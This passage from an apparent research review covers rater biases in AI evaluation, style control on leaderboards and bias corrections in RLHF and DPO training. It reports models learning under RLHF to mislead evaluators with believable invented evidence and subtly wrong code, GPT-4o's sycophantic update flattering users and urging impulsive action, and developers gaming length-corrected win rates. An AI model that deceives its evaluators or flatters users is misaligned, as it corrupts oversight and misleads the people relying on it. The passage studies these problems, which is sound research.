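Training did not reduce the correlation between the students' scores for different qualities, which averaged 0.42 after training and 0.39 without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. True halo is unlikely to explain either figure. The correlations compare students who watched the same performance, so they must come mostly from differences between the students, such as general leniency or a favorable overall impression.

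Ratings can become more accurate while remaining just as uniform. The experts gave the weak executive 2.7 for analysis, decisiveness, leadership and confrontation, and 3.5 for sensitivity to other people. Suppose an untrained student gives 3.5 for everything and a trained student gives 2.8 for everything. The average error falls from 0.64 points to 0.22, but the trained student has missed the executive's one relative strength. Training has corrected the student's overall impression of the executive, but the student still bases every score on it.

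Differences between an executive's qualities accounted for only 3.0% of the variation in trained students' scores, compared with 2.3% for untrained students. A project could therefore train its raters, find that they catch more bad answers, and still get a reward model that associates tidy formatting with accuracy.

The study used only two videos, so the students may have been reacting to something else about the executives, such as their age or looks. The untrained group also had no practice video, which could explain some of its generosity. If training mostly helps people recognize poor work, it may help less when raters compare two answers from strong models, since both are usually good.

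### Calibration sessions for AI raters

Many AI rating projects hold a calibration session, in which raters discuss the scale before starting work. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents*, for example, Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues (2026) at the software company Salesforce had three people score 209 recordings of a customer-service voice agent on eight qualities, such as clarity and natural delivery. The five-point scales had written descriptions at 1, 3 and 5, and the raters held a structured calibration meeting before the main batch.

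The raters still used the scales differently. One rater's average for speech clarity was 3.74 while another's was 4.85, and the gap for audio clarity was just as wide. The correlations between their rankings of the recordings were also low, averaging between 0.01 and 0.47 depending on the quality being rated. This is partly because most recordings were good, and when nearly every score is a 4 or a 5, raters have little real variation to agree about.

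The study also contains an informal test for halo. The researchers damaged some recordings by cutting off the peaks of the sound wave, which makes audio harsh. On all eight clips they analyzed, the raters' average score for audio clarity fell by at least one point, while the average scores for natural delivery and overall fidelity never fell that far. So the three raters seem to have noticed a serious fault in one quality without marking down everything else. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, lowered its scores for delivery and fidelity on four clips and for clarity on none.

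The study used only eight clips and would not have detected a halo of less than one point. It also included no raters who had skipped the calibration meeting, so the meeting may have had nothing to do with the result. None of the experiments described here compares trained and untrained raters of AI answers, so the case for training them rests on research about job performance.

A large project could run that comparison itself. It would randomly assign new raters to either frame-of-reference training or the same amount of practice without feedback, then have both groups rate answers with planted errors. It would need about 63 raters in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference in accuracy of d = 0.5. It could then use the mismatched-answer test to see whether training also reduced halo, by checking whether trained raters still report extra contradictions in an answer to the wrong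 prompt.

### Professional error marking in machine translation

Machine translation is the nearest comparison because its researchers have long relied on human scores. In 2021, Markus Freitag and colleagues at Google had professional translators re-evaluate leading systems from a 2020 competition. Crowdworkers had given each translation an overall score, while the professionals marked individual errors and gave each a category and severity.

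Error marking ranked the systems substantially differently from the crowd's scores and put human translations clearly ahead of machine ones. A developer who relied on the crowd's scores could have chosen the wrong system or concluded too early that machine translation was as good as human translation.

This was not a test of halo or training. The professionals knew more about translation than the crowd and could see the whole document, so better marking instructions were only one of several advantages. Those systems are also long out of date. But error marking should help against halo because raters have to point to a particular passage, which they can't do from a vague feeling that the translation is poor.

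A project that marks errors also has to decide how much each one counts. The professionals' scheme generally counted a major error as 5 points and a minor one as 1. An AI answer with one major and two minor errors would lose 7 points, while one with six minor errors would lose 6. If the project counted every error equally, the second answer would seem twice as bad as the first. Writing the weights down lets people debate them before rating starts.

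### Separate scores and separate raters

A simpler change is to ask raters to score each quality separately. Wu and Aji tried this in their experiment with deliberately flawed answers, where crowdworkers had ranked long answers with major errors above short correct ones. In their Multi-Elo system, judges compare two answers independently on accuracy, helpfulness and language, and each quality gets its own Elo rating.

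The change made GPT-4 a significantly better judge, especially of accuracy, but did not significantly improve crowdworkers' judgments. This is probably because GPT-4 had already identified errors that most crowdworkers had missed. In the original comparisons, it sometimes identified factual errors in a long answer and still chose that answer over a short correct one. Its response to a separate question about accuracy could reflect those errors. Most crowdworkers had not checked the facts unless a mistake was glaring, so they had no further errors to report when asked about accuracy separately.

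Separate scores are most useful when raters know enough to tell the qualities apart. They can also reveal conflicts that a single overall vote hides. If an answer wins on language but loses on accuracy, the project's staff can decide which matters more.

Having a different person rate each quality goes further. If one rater scores tone and another checks facts, the first rater's liking for the tone can't affect the second rater's scores. Results from AI judges give some reason to expect a benefit, since asking them about each criterion in a separate request roughly halved their residual halo. But a crowdworker who only checks facts still reads the prose, and in the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, even the separate raters who marked errors missed more of them when the wording was assertive.

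In a stronger version, the fact-checker would see a list of plain claims, such as "the bridge opened in 1932", instead of the answer's prose. Another person or a language model would write the list. It must keep every hedge. It must also include every claim, since the checker would miss errors in any that were left out. This method costs more because each answer needs several people, so it makes most sense for medical, legal and other high-stakes prompts.

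### Reading, time and fatigue

Raters miss some errors because they never read them. For *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), de Langis, Walker and colleagues blurred the text of 1,000 preference pairs so that people had to move a mouse over the words to read them. They recruited 300 people, and three judged each pair. Participants rarely skipped the opening of an answer but skipped more and more words towards the end, particularly in answers they later rejected.

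Raters in a study by de Langis and colleagues reread the answer they chose more often than the one they rejected (38% of cases compared with 25%). Among those who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen answer last. The researchers suggest that people often form a judgement partway through and then confirm it. This pattern could easily produce a halo effect, because an attractive opening can decide the rater's choice before they reach a mistake in the final paragraph. The study didn't test accuracy, however, and using a mouse to reveal text may have changed how people read.

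Managers can't treat a long reading time as proof of a good judgement. People who disagreed with each other had read slightly more slowly than people who agreed, at 338 milliseconds per word compared with 315. Difficult pairs probably caused both the slow reading and the disagreement, so the result doesn't show that reading slowly makes judgements worse.

A compulsory wait is also a weak remedy. In Wu and Aji's experiment, crowdworkers checked few facts despite a 20-second delay. The experts did better and took about two minutes per comparison, but they also differed from the crowdworkers in education.

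de Langis and colleagues recommend comprehension questions about the later part of each answer. A project might ask what the last paragraph advises before it lets the rater vote. That would encourage people to read to the end, although they could still believe a false statement once they got there.

Holding raters accountable may also help. In *Effects of Rater Accountability* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995), 247 students rated someone's performance in a simulation. Those who believed they would have to justify their ratings were more accurate, but also more responsive to pressure to be lenient. Asking raters for reasons could therefore backfire if they think the manager wants a particular model to win. Salvemini, Reilly and Smither (1993) found that offering raters money for accuracy also made their ratings more accurate. An AI project could pay a bonus based on how many planted errors each rater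 catches, which would reward careful reading without rewarding agreement with the majority.

Tired raters could rely more on cues because they have less energy for checking. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose, as a hypothesis to test, that stressful or distressing work may change which answers raters prefer. If workers under the same conditions shift in the same direction, averaging their ratings will not remove the bias.

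A project can test whether raters' preference for longer or better-formatted answers grows during a shift by logging how long each person has been working and inserting pairs of answers edited to differ in only one cue, such as length. The pairs are placed at random points in the shift because harder prompts might otherwise happen to come late in the day. If the preference does grow, shorter shifts will do more good than another training course.

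### Required fact checks

Telling raters to check facts was not enough in the assertiveness experiment. Letting them choose what to check is also risky, because Sah and colleagues found that people may seek feedback less often when a source sounds confident.

A project can avoid this by choosing the claims at random and requiring a source for each one. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, two of them false. Someone who checks three at random will catch at least one of the false claims 53% of the time:

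$$1-\frac{8}{10}\times\frac{7}{9}\times\frac{6}{8}=0.53$$

Checking five raises the chance to 78%, and checking all ten finds both errors if the sources are good. The main weakness of partial checks is that three checks cover less of a long answer, because it contains more claims. If an answer has 20 claims and one is false, three checks will miss it 85% of the time. A fixed number of checks therefore favors long answers, while checking a fixed proportion of claims treats long and short answers more evenly.

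Raters should do these checks before giving an overall preference. Otherwise they may look for sources that support the answer they already like, much as the participants in the reading study went back to the one they had chosen.

### AI-written critiques

An AI can also search for errors and show the rater a critique. In 2022, a team at OpenAI trained language models to criticize summaries, and people who saw the critiques found about 50% more flaws. In 2024, another OpenAI team trained a model called CriticGPT to find bugs in code. It caught more bugs than human contractors did, and reviewers preferred its critiques to the contractors' in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors.

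CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with it made fewer false reports than it did alone and caught a similar number of real bugs. Today's models are far more capable than either of these systems, so the size of the benefit may have changed, but raters still have to decide which criticisms to believe.

False criticisms make up a larger share of all criticisms as the answers improve. Suppose a critic flags 80% of answers that contain a serious error and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. The table shows the results for a batch of 1,000 answers.

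| Answers with a serious error | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 33% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 70% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 93% |

A rater who accepts every flag in the last row would penalize about 12 good answers for each bad one. Checking each flag avoids this, but people who can't check may believe the critic. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants who got no feedback were persuaded about as often by a consistently wrong assistant as by an accurate one. A fluent, confident critique could create the same kind of halo as a fluent, confident answer.

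To limit this risk, each criticism should quote the passage it concerns and give evidence the rater can open. The rater should mark each criticism as right or wrong before voting, and the critic should examine both answers, since criticizing only one would bias the comparison. The project can also plant some false criticisms among the correct ones. Raters who reject most of the correct criticisms along with the false ones are ignoring the critic, and raters who accept nearly all of them are deferring to it.

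## Subtracting the effect of cues from scores

A statistical model can estimate how much the cues affected raters' votes and remove that effect from the final scores. Leaderboards call this style control and use it so that a model gains less from writing longer or more heavily formatted answers. The method works on votes already collected, but it removes everything that goes along with a cue, including real quality.

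### How style control works

*Does style matter?* (2024) introduced the method on Chatbot Arena, which the research group LMSYS ran at the time. The ordinary leaderboard fits the Bradley-Terry model with one score for each AI model, rather than one for each answer. Each vote becomes a row with 1 for the model on the left, −1 for the model on the right and 0 for all the others. A regression then finds the scores that best predict which model won.

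Style control adds a column for each cue. LMSYS used four: the answer's length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. The chance that model A beats model B becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\sigma\big(r_A-r_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\gamma_2 z_2+\gamma_3 z_3+\gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

where each z measures how much more of a cue A's answer has than B's, and each γ is the weight voters appear to give that cue. The regression estimates the weights and the models' scores together.

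For length, z starts as a relative difference:

$$\frac{\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A+\text{length}_B}$$

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33, although both pairs are 20 tokens apart. The method then divides each difference by the standard deviation of the differences to get z. If the standard deviation were 0.3, for example, an answer of 650 tokens compared with one of 350 would have z = 1.

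The regression can separate a model's score from the effect of length because each model's answers vary in length. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B when A's answer is longer and 50% when A's answer is shorter. Both groups of votes compare the same two models, so the regression attributes the difference to length.

The published score leaves out the cue terms, so the gap between two models' scores predicts how people would vote if the answers had equal length and formatting.

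### What the coefficients mean

Chen, Chiang and colleagues published newer coefficients for Arena in April 2025, from a regression that also included tone and emojis. *RSI Arena*, which follows Arena's method, explains that the cue coefficients are in log-odds and that one unit equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. The last two columns use the 2025 coefficients to show how a lead of one standard deviation changes an even contest.

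| Cue | Coefficient, 2024 | Coefficient, 2025 | Win rate | Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.2381 | 55.9% | 41 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.0290 | 50.7% | 5 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.0201 | 50.5% | 3 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.0135 | 50.3% | 2 |

Longer answers tend to contain more formatting, so the regression splits the effect between cues that usually appear together. When LMSYS left length out in 2024, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold text from 0.019 to 0.056. The smaller coefficients therefore don't show that voters hardly notice formatting.

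With fewer votes, the way the adjustment is divided among individual cues is close to arbitrary. *RSI Arena*, where people compared models that AI agents had trained, estimated the coefficient for bold text at 0.223 in its first round (about 800 votes) and −0.007 in its second (about 1,100 votes). A small project can learn something from the combined adjustment, but it shouldn't conclude from the bold text coefficient that its raters prefer bold text.

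The combined adjustment can still change a close result. In the first round of *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA's own version of the base model led the best agent-trained version by 21 points before style control and by one point after it.

### How Arena's rankings changed

Style control noticeably changed the order of models on Chatbot Arena in August 2024. Those models are long out of date, but the changes show which ones gained from the old scoring.

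| Model | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Small models that wrote long answers fell in the rankings, and Claude models rose. LMSYS's announcement also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but the model's overall rank did not change, and its rank on hard prompts rose only from fourth to third. In the 2025 analysis, which also controlled for tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

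Style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, according to *RSI Arena*. LMArena released the code behind the site's rankings in *Arena-Rank*, so anyone can now rerun the calculation.

Arena doesn't apply the same correction everywhere. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the site made the ordinary Bradley-Terry model the default for its search leaderboard, after noticing that style affected votes differently there. In May 2026, Arena added two terms for a new source of votes, ordinary chats that the site had turned into comparisons between two random models. In these votes, people favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to.

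The term for position is the easiest to defend, since an answer doesn't get better by appearing on the left. The term for coming from the same company is a little less certain, because such a model might really continue the conversation more smoothly.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The same idea works on an AI judge. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's answers to 805 instructions with its own, and it favored long ones. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both sets of answers were equally long. They fitted a regression with three parts:

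$$P(\text{model wins})=\sigma\big(\text{model}+\phi\tanh(\Delta L/s)+\text{instruction}\big)$$

Here ΔL is the difference in length, s is its standard deviation, and φ is the judge's weight on length for that model. The tanh flattens out, so the thousandth extra word counts for much less than the tenth. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder than others. Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and averaged the predictions over all instructions to get the corrected win rate.

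"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested its correction for answer length by telling models to be concise or detailed. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed. After correction, the rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The concise answers still won less than half the time, perhaps because some had left out useful content.

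The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07 for the improvement). This is evidence that GPT-4 Turbo overvalued length more than people did. It doesn't show that the corrected ranking is free of length bias, because the Arena votes were also biased by length.

A developer can also exploit the correction. If a model cuts its answers to a few characters except where it has done well, all its losses are short answers. The regression then attributes the losses to length and predicts that the model would do very well at full length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ brought it down to 12.2%, still more than three times the original. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that even without this trick, one model's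 corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% depending on the length requested.

### Loading time on SEAL Showdown

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard built into a chat application, where users occasionally compare an answer from their current model with one from another model. Answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. The leaderboard controls for length, the number of formatting elements and the time each answer took to load. The table shows ranks under different controls in September 2025.

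| Model | No control | Loading time only | Length only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 8 |

Users preferred slower answers, so controlling for response time alone lowers the score of the version of Claude that reasons before it replies. Scale AI suggests that people take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that something it didn't measure could explain the preference.

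Some of the apparent reward for waiting on SEAL Showdown may be a reward for better answers, which controlling for response time would also remove. Delays there often reflected how hard a model was thinking, and Scale AI found that the thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones on difficult prompts. On the French site compar:IA, delays caused by congestion were unrelated to thinking and did not help answers win.

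The effect of these controls also depends on the task. When *Copilot Arena* (2025), a platform for comparing AI models that write code, controlled for response time and length, its broad tiers of models barely changed.

### When subtraction removes real quality

The same problem affects length. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right. Because the longer answers win, the regression attributes their whole advantage to length.

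A hypothetical example shows how much damage this can do. Model L's answers are one standard deviation longer than model S's. Raters favor length by 0.24 in log-odds per standard deviation, of which 0.16 reflects useful content and 0.08 is bias. Apart from length, S is better by 0.10.

| Method | L's lead in log-odds | Elo points | L's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw votes | 0.14 | 24 | 53.5% |
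| Bias removed, useful content kept | 0.06 | 10 | 51.5% |
| Whole length effect removed | −0.10 | −17 | 47.5% |

L should have a narrow lead. The raw votes overstate that lead by 0.08, but full style control understates it by 0.16 and puts the wrong model first. Whether style control improves a ranking depends on how much of the length effect is bias, which we can't tell from the votes.

If a corrected ranking agrees more closely with independent tests than the raw ranking does, that is some evidence that the correction helped. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) made this comparison using about 137,000 French votes from compar:IA, controlling for formatting, length and several features of the language, such as readability. The full adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell by 48. But comparisons with outside benchmarks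 did not show that the adjusted ranking measured ability better than the raw one.

This result makes it hard to call the adjusted ranking the true one, but it doesn't prove that the adjustment was useless, because benchmarks measure only part of what people want from an answer. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the adjusted and unadjusted rankings side by side. That would at least show readers which models' positions depend on the adjustment.

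### Cues, prompts and people that one coefficient misses

Style control can only subtract the effects of cues that someone has listed. In the French votes, answers with a one-standard-deviation lead in vocabulary variety had 16.8% higher odds of winning, compared with 11.0% for the same lead in bold text and 8.3% for length. Vocabulary variety was almost unrelated to length, so a leaderboard that controls only for length and formatting leaves the effect of variety in the scores. None of the controls described here adjusts for confident wording either, even though crowdworkers missed the most factual errors in assertive answers.

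Adding more cues to the list isn't a complete solution, because each extra control might subtract something that readers were right to value. A varied vocabulary, for example, may be a sign of good writing.

Some of a cue's effect may remain in the score even when the cue is included in the formula. In the second round of *RSI Arena*, the agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used people's votes to improve the model it had trained. The model's typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and after controlling for length, its gap to NVIDIA's version shrank from 207 points to 35. The model had probably improved, since a 61-token answer is often too short to be much use. But the formula assumes that each standard deviation of extra length has the same effect, and if the first few hundred tokens have a larger one, some of the length effect would remain in the score.

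A single coefficient also averages the bias across different kinds of prompt. If raters' bias towards length is 0.48 for explanations and zero for quick facts, and the two kinds are equally common, the estimated coefficient will be about 0.24. Correcting with that number removes only half of the unearned advantage of a model that writes at length only in explanations, and it wrongly penalizes a model that writes at length only for quick facts. The French data contain a milder example, in which bold text was much less strongly associated with winning in conversations of several turns.

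People also differ, as the PRISM ratings showed for length. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) computed a separate ranking for each of 115 active Chatbot Arena users. With Bradley-Terry scores, the individual rankings had an average correlation of only 0.04 with the overall ranking. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most individuals.

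The data can't support a conclusion that strong. Some of these users had cast only 25 votes, spread over as many as 20 models, so their personal rankings must be very noisy. The same votes gave an average correlation of 0.43 when the researchers used Elo ratings, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the method.

### Setting the discount from expert-checked answers

A project can subtract only part of the length effect, using expert judgements to estimate how much weight length deserves. Experts judge a sample of the same pairs, answering the same question as the raters, and the project runs the same regression on their choices. The coefficient to use for the subtraction is the raters' length coefficient minus the experts'.

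In the example of models L and S, the raters' coefficient is 0.24. If the experts' coefficient is 0.16, the discount is 0.08. The project refits the leaderboard with the length coefficient fixed at 0.08 rather than estimated by the regression, and L correctly comes out ahead by 0.06.

Estimating the experts' coefficient precisely takes a large sample. For fairly even contests, its 95% margin of error is roughly 4/√n, where n is the number of pairs. With 400 pairs the margin is 0.20, too wide to be useful for estimating a figure of 0.16. Even with 2,500 pairs it is 0.08, so the right discount could be anything from 0 to 0.16, and L's corrected lead anything from 0.14 to −0.02.

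Choosing pairs with larger differences in length gives a more precise estimate from the same number of pairs. If one answer in every pair is two standard deviations longer than the other, the margin for 2,500 pairs falls to 0.04. The discount is then between 0.04 and 0.12, and L stays ahead across that range. This assumes that length matters in the same proportion for ordinary pairs, so the experts should judge some of those as well.

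If the experts are also swayed by length, the discount will be too small. When the score is meant to measure accuracy, having them verify a list of plain claims reduces this risk. Quick facts and explanations probably need separate discounts, each with its own sample.

The discount can also go out of date. After 0.08 is subtracted, longer answers still score 0.16 higher per standard deviation of length, so a developer could raise a model's score by padding its answers. The project should therefore repeat the expert check when new models join the leaderboard, particularly if their answers are longer than those in the original sample.

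## Correcting for cues when a model is trained on the ratings

To change how a model writes, developers have to correct its training, because adjusting a leaderboard only changes how people read the model's scores. They can penalize a cue, score it separately, train the reward model on edited answers, or attribute part of each vote to the rater's bias. Each method can overcorrect or push the model towards a cue that nobody was monitoring.

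### How training amplifies a cue

Uncorrected training can turn a mild preference for length into much longer answers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained small Llama models by reinforcement learning against a reward model. The average answer on WebGPT, a set of questions with human votes, grew from 100 tokens to 230. Answers to technical questions grew from 203 to 257, and replies in conversations with synthetic preferences grew from 59 to 94.

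The predicted ratings rose too, so the researchers checked how much of that gain came from length. They sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared scores before and after training within each band. If the content had improved, answers of the same length should have scored higher. Gains within the bands made up only 2% of the total improvement on WebGPT, 27% for the conversations, and 53% for the technical questions, where answers were already close to the length limit.

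Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. AI judges preferred the resulting model to the starting one in 56% of WebGPT comparisons, against 58% for the model trained with the real reward model. The judges may have favored longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because choosing the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced even longer answers that won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length seems to have made the answers more detailed as well as longer.

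Reward models can learn formatting preferences from very little data. Zhang and colleagues removed all the answers with bold text or lists from a preference dataset, trained a reward model on the rest, and tested it on pairs that differed only in format. It chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which the answer with a list was always marked as better. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the training data, the figure rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it rose to 77.5%. Adding 0.7% of pairs that favored bold text raised the rate at which the model chose bold text from 57.5% to 88%.

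Real raters don't favor lists every time, so these figures show how sensitive a reward model is to such a preference, not how biased an ordinary one will be. But language models trained with these reward models picked up the bias and used more bold text and lists. The bias grew fastest when the language model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score. One round of this with 20,000 prompts had about the same effect as ordinary DPO with 60,000, probably because new answers give the model more chances to learn which formats score well.

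### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

When training makes a model's mistakes more persuasive, the change is harder to notice than an increase in lists. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct.

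The evaluators judged answers from before and after reinforcement learning without knowing which was which. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but the evaluators approved answers more often after training than before. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
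|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Both versions of the story model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more believable and its arguments had fewer contradictions. Incorrect programs from the trained model often passed every test the evaluators wrote, while those from the untrained one typically failed the first test. The evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained models' work. They used the full three minutes on the stories for both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

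The experiment has a serious flaw, however. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that during training the model was given only the first 482 tokens of stories that averaged about 5,000. They estimate that 86 to 88% of the examples did not contain enough of the story to answer the question. The reward model was never given the story, so it could reward arguments that sounded right but could not check whether they were.

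They repeated the training for the first row of the table with a newer model, the full stories and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the original result, but the model mattered too. Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, which the paper does not mention.

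Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, in which people did approve more wrong answers from these particular models. That study can't show how often this happens when a developer gives the model and the reward model the information they need. It is more useful as a warning about projects whose raters can't check the facts. Votes from such raters also say little about whether an answer is true, so training on them mostly rewards persuasiveness.

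### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later.

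OpenAI's update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that users' ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers. Research summarized in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points to the same likely cause. But OpenAI called its assessment early, and it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, so nobody knows how much the user ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

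The problem got through OpenAI's testing. The model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the positive results. Users' opinions of a flattering model are subject to the same bias as the training data, so the user trial was unlikely to reveal the problem.

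Users who give thumbs-up ratings are often reacting to praise of their own ideas, while paid raters comparing responses may be reading praise of someone else's. The size of the effect of praise in one kind of data is therefore a poor guide to its size in the other.

### A length penalty inside DPO

The most direct correction tells the training how much of each vote to blame on length. R-DPO, which *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced, does this by adding one term to the DPO loss. Let u be the gap between the scores that DPO gives the chosen and rejected answers. Ordinary DPO minimizes −log σ(u), while R-DPO minimizes

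$$-\log \sigma\big(u+\alpha(L_{\text{chosen}}-L_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

where L is the length of an answer and α is a number the developer picks. Suppose α is 0.005 and the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer. Length then accounts for 0.5 of the log-odds in its favor, so the model has less to learn from the vote. If the chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter, it won despite its length, and the model learns more from it than it would under ordinary DPO.

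The result depends heavily on α. At 0.02, a strength used in the original work, the same 100 tokens count for 2.0 in log-odds, as if raters picked the longer of two equally good answers 88% of the time. When Ferrara and colleagues tried that value on the MultiPref votes, answers shrank to 138 tokens, less than half the length the starting model wrote. They used 0.005 in their main comparison.

Penalties had already caused problems in the older method. Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to limit length during reinforcement learning, but answers still ended up longer than at the start. Stricter penalties often stopped the model from learning anything. Their best result on WebGPT came from rescaling the rewards, which cut the average answer from 230 tokens to 128. AI judges preferred the two models almost equally often (49% to 51%).

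### Separate scores for quality and format

A developer who uses a reward model can try to confine the bias to a part of it and then throw that part away. ODIN, a method from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. Only the quality head goes on to train the language model. Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to bold text and lists. If q is the quality score, f the format score and n the number of bold words or list items, their loss has this form:

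$$-\log\sigma\big((q+f)_{\text{chosen}}-(q+f)_{\text{rejected}}\big)+\lambda\big(|\rho(q,n)|-\rho(f,n)\big)$$

The left-hand part trains the two scores together to predict the raters' votes, as a single score normally would. In the right-hand part, ρ is a correlation across a batch of answers. Minimizing this part pushes the correlation between the quality score and formatting towards zero and makes the format score follow formatting as closely as possible. The number λ sets how strongly the training enforces this.

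At first, many batches contained no bold text because it is rare. This made the correlation unstable, and the reward model got worse at recognizing good answers. The researchers largely solved this by grouping the pairs with bold text together and skipping the correlation in batches without any. The table compares this improved version with deleting every pair that contained bold text or lists. Accuracy is measured on a standard set of test pairs, excluding those that formatting might have influenced.

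| Training | Chose bold version | Chose list version | Accuracy, hard chat | Accuracy, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 71.4% | 85.1% |
| Formatted pairs deleted | 49.0% | 52.5% | 64.4% | 81.4% |
| Two heads | 50.5% | 53.0% | 72.8% | 89.7% |

Deletion and the two-headed version both brought the reward model close to the neutral 50%. The two-headed version kept all the data, while deletion removed 57% of it and lowered accuracy.

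These figures describe the reward model, not a language model trained with it. Like style control, the method aims to remove any correlation with the cue, which is easier to defend for bold text than for length.

### Training on edited pairs

Another approach is to show the reward model examples in which the answer with the cue loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with existing preference pairs in which neither answer had the cue, such as jargon. They had GPT-4o add jargon to the rejected answer and labeled the original chosen answer as the winner. They then trained the reward model further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena.

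This is safer than labeling a jargon-filled answer as worse than its own plain version, because the rewritten answer was already the worse of the two. But the new label is correct only if the cue didn't improve the answer enough to change the outcome, and the pair doesn't show how much weight the cue should get.

After the correction, the reward model disagreed with the majority of three people about edited answers 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%, averaged over five cues. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 percentage points) and jargon (17.1), and by only 3.4 for length.

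Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and agreement. Before the correction, the reward model favored lists about as much as people did and sycophantic answers less than people did, but the new pairs reduced both preferences. A project should therefore measure how far its reward model differs from people on a cue before making pairs that penalize that cue.

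When Bharadwaj and colleagues combined the pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, the reward model's preference for the longer version fell from 60.1% to 45.2%. People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, so nearly half of the gap between the model and people remained. Accuracy on general test pairs dropped by about 0.9%.

### A bias term for each rater

BA-DPO, which Ferrara and colleagues published in September 2026, estimates the strength of the bias from the votes during training instead of asking the developer to set it. It adds to DPO the rater's bias θ from their extended Bradley-Terry model. For a vote by rater k, the loss is

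$$-\log\sigma\big(u+\theta_k(\delta_{\text{chosen}}-\delta_{\text{rejected}})\big)$$

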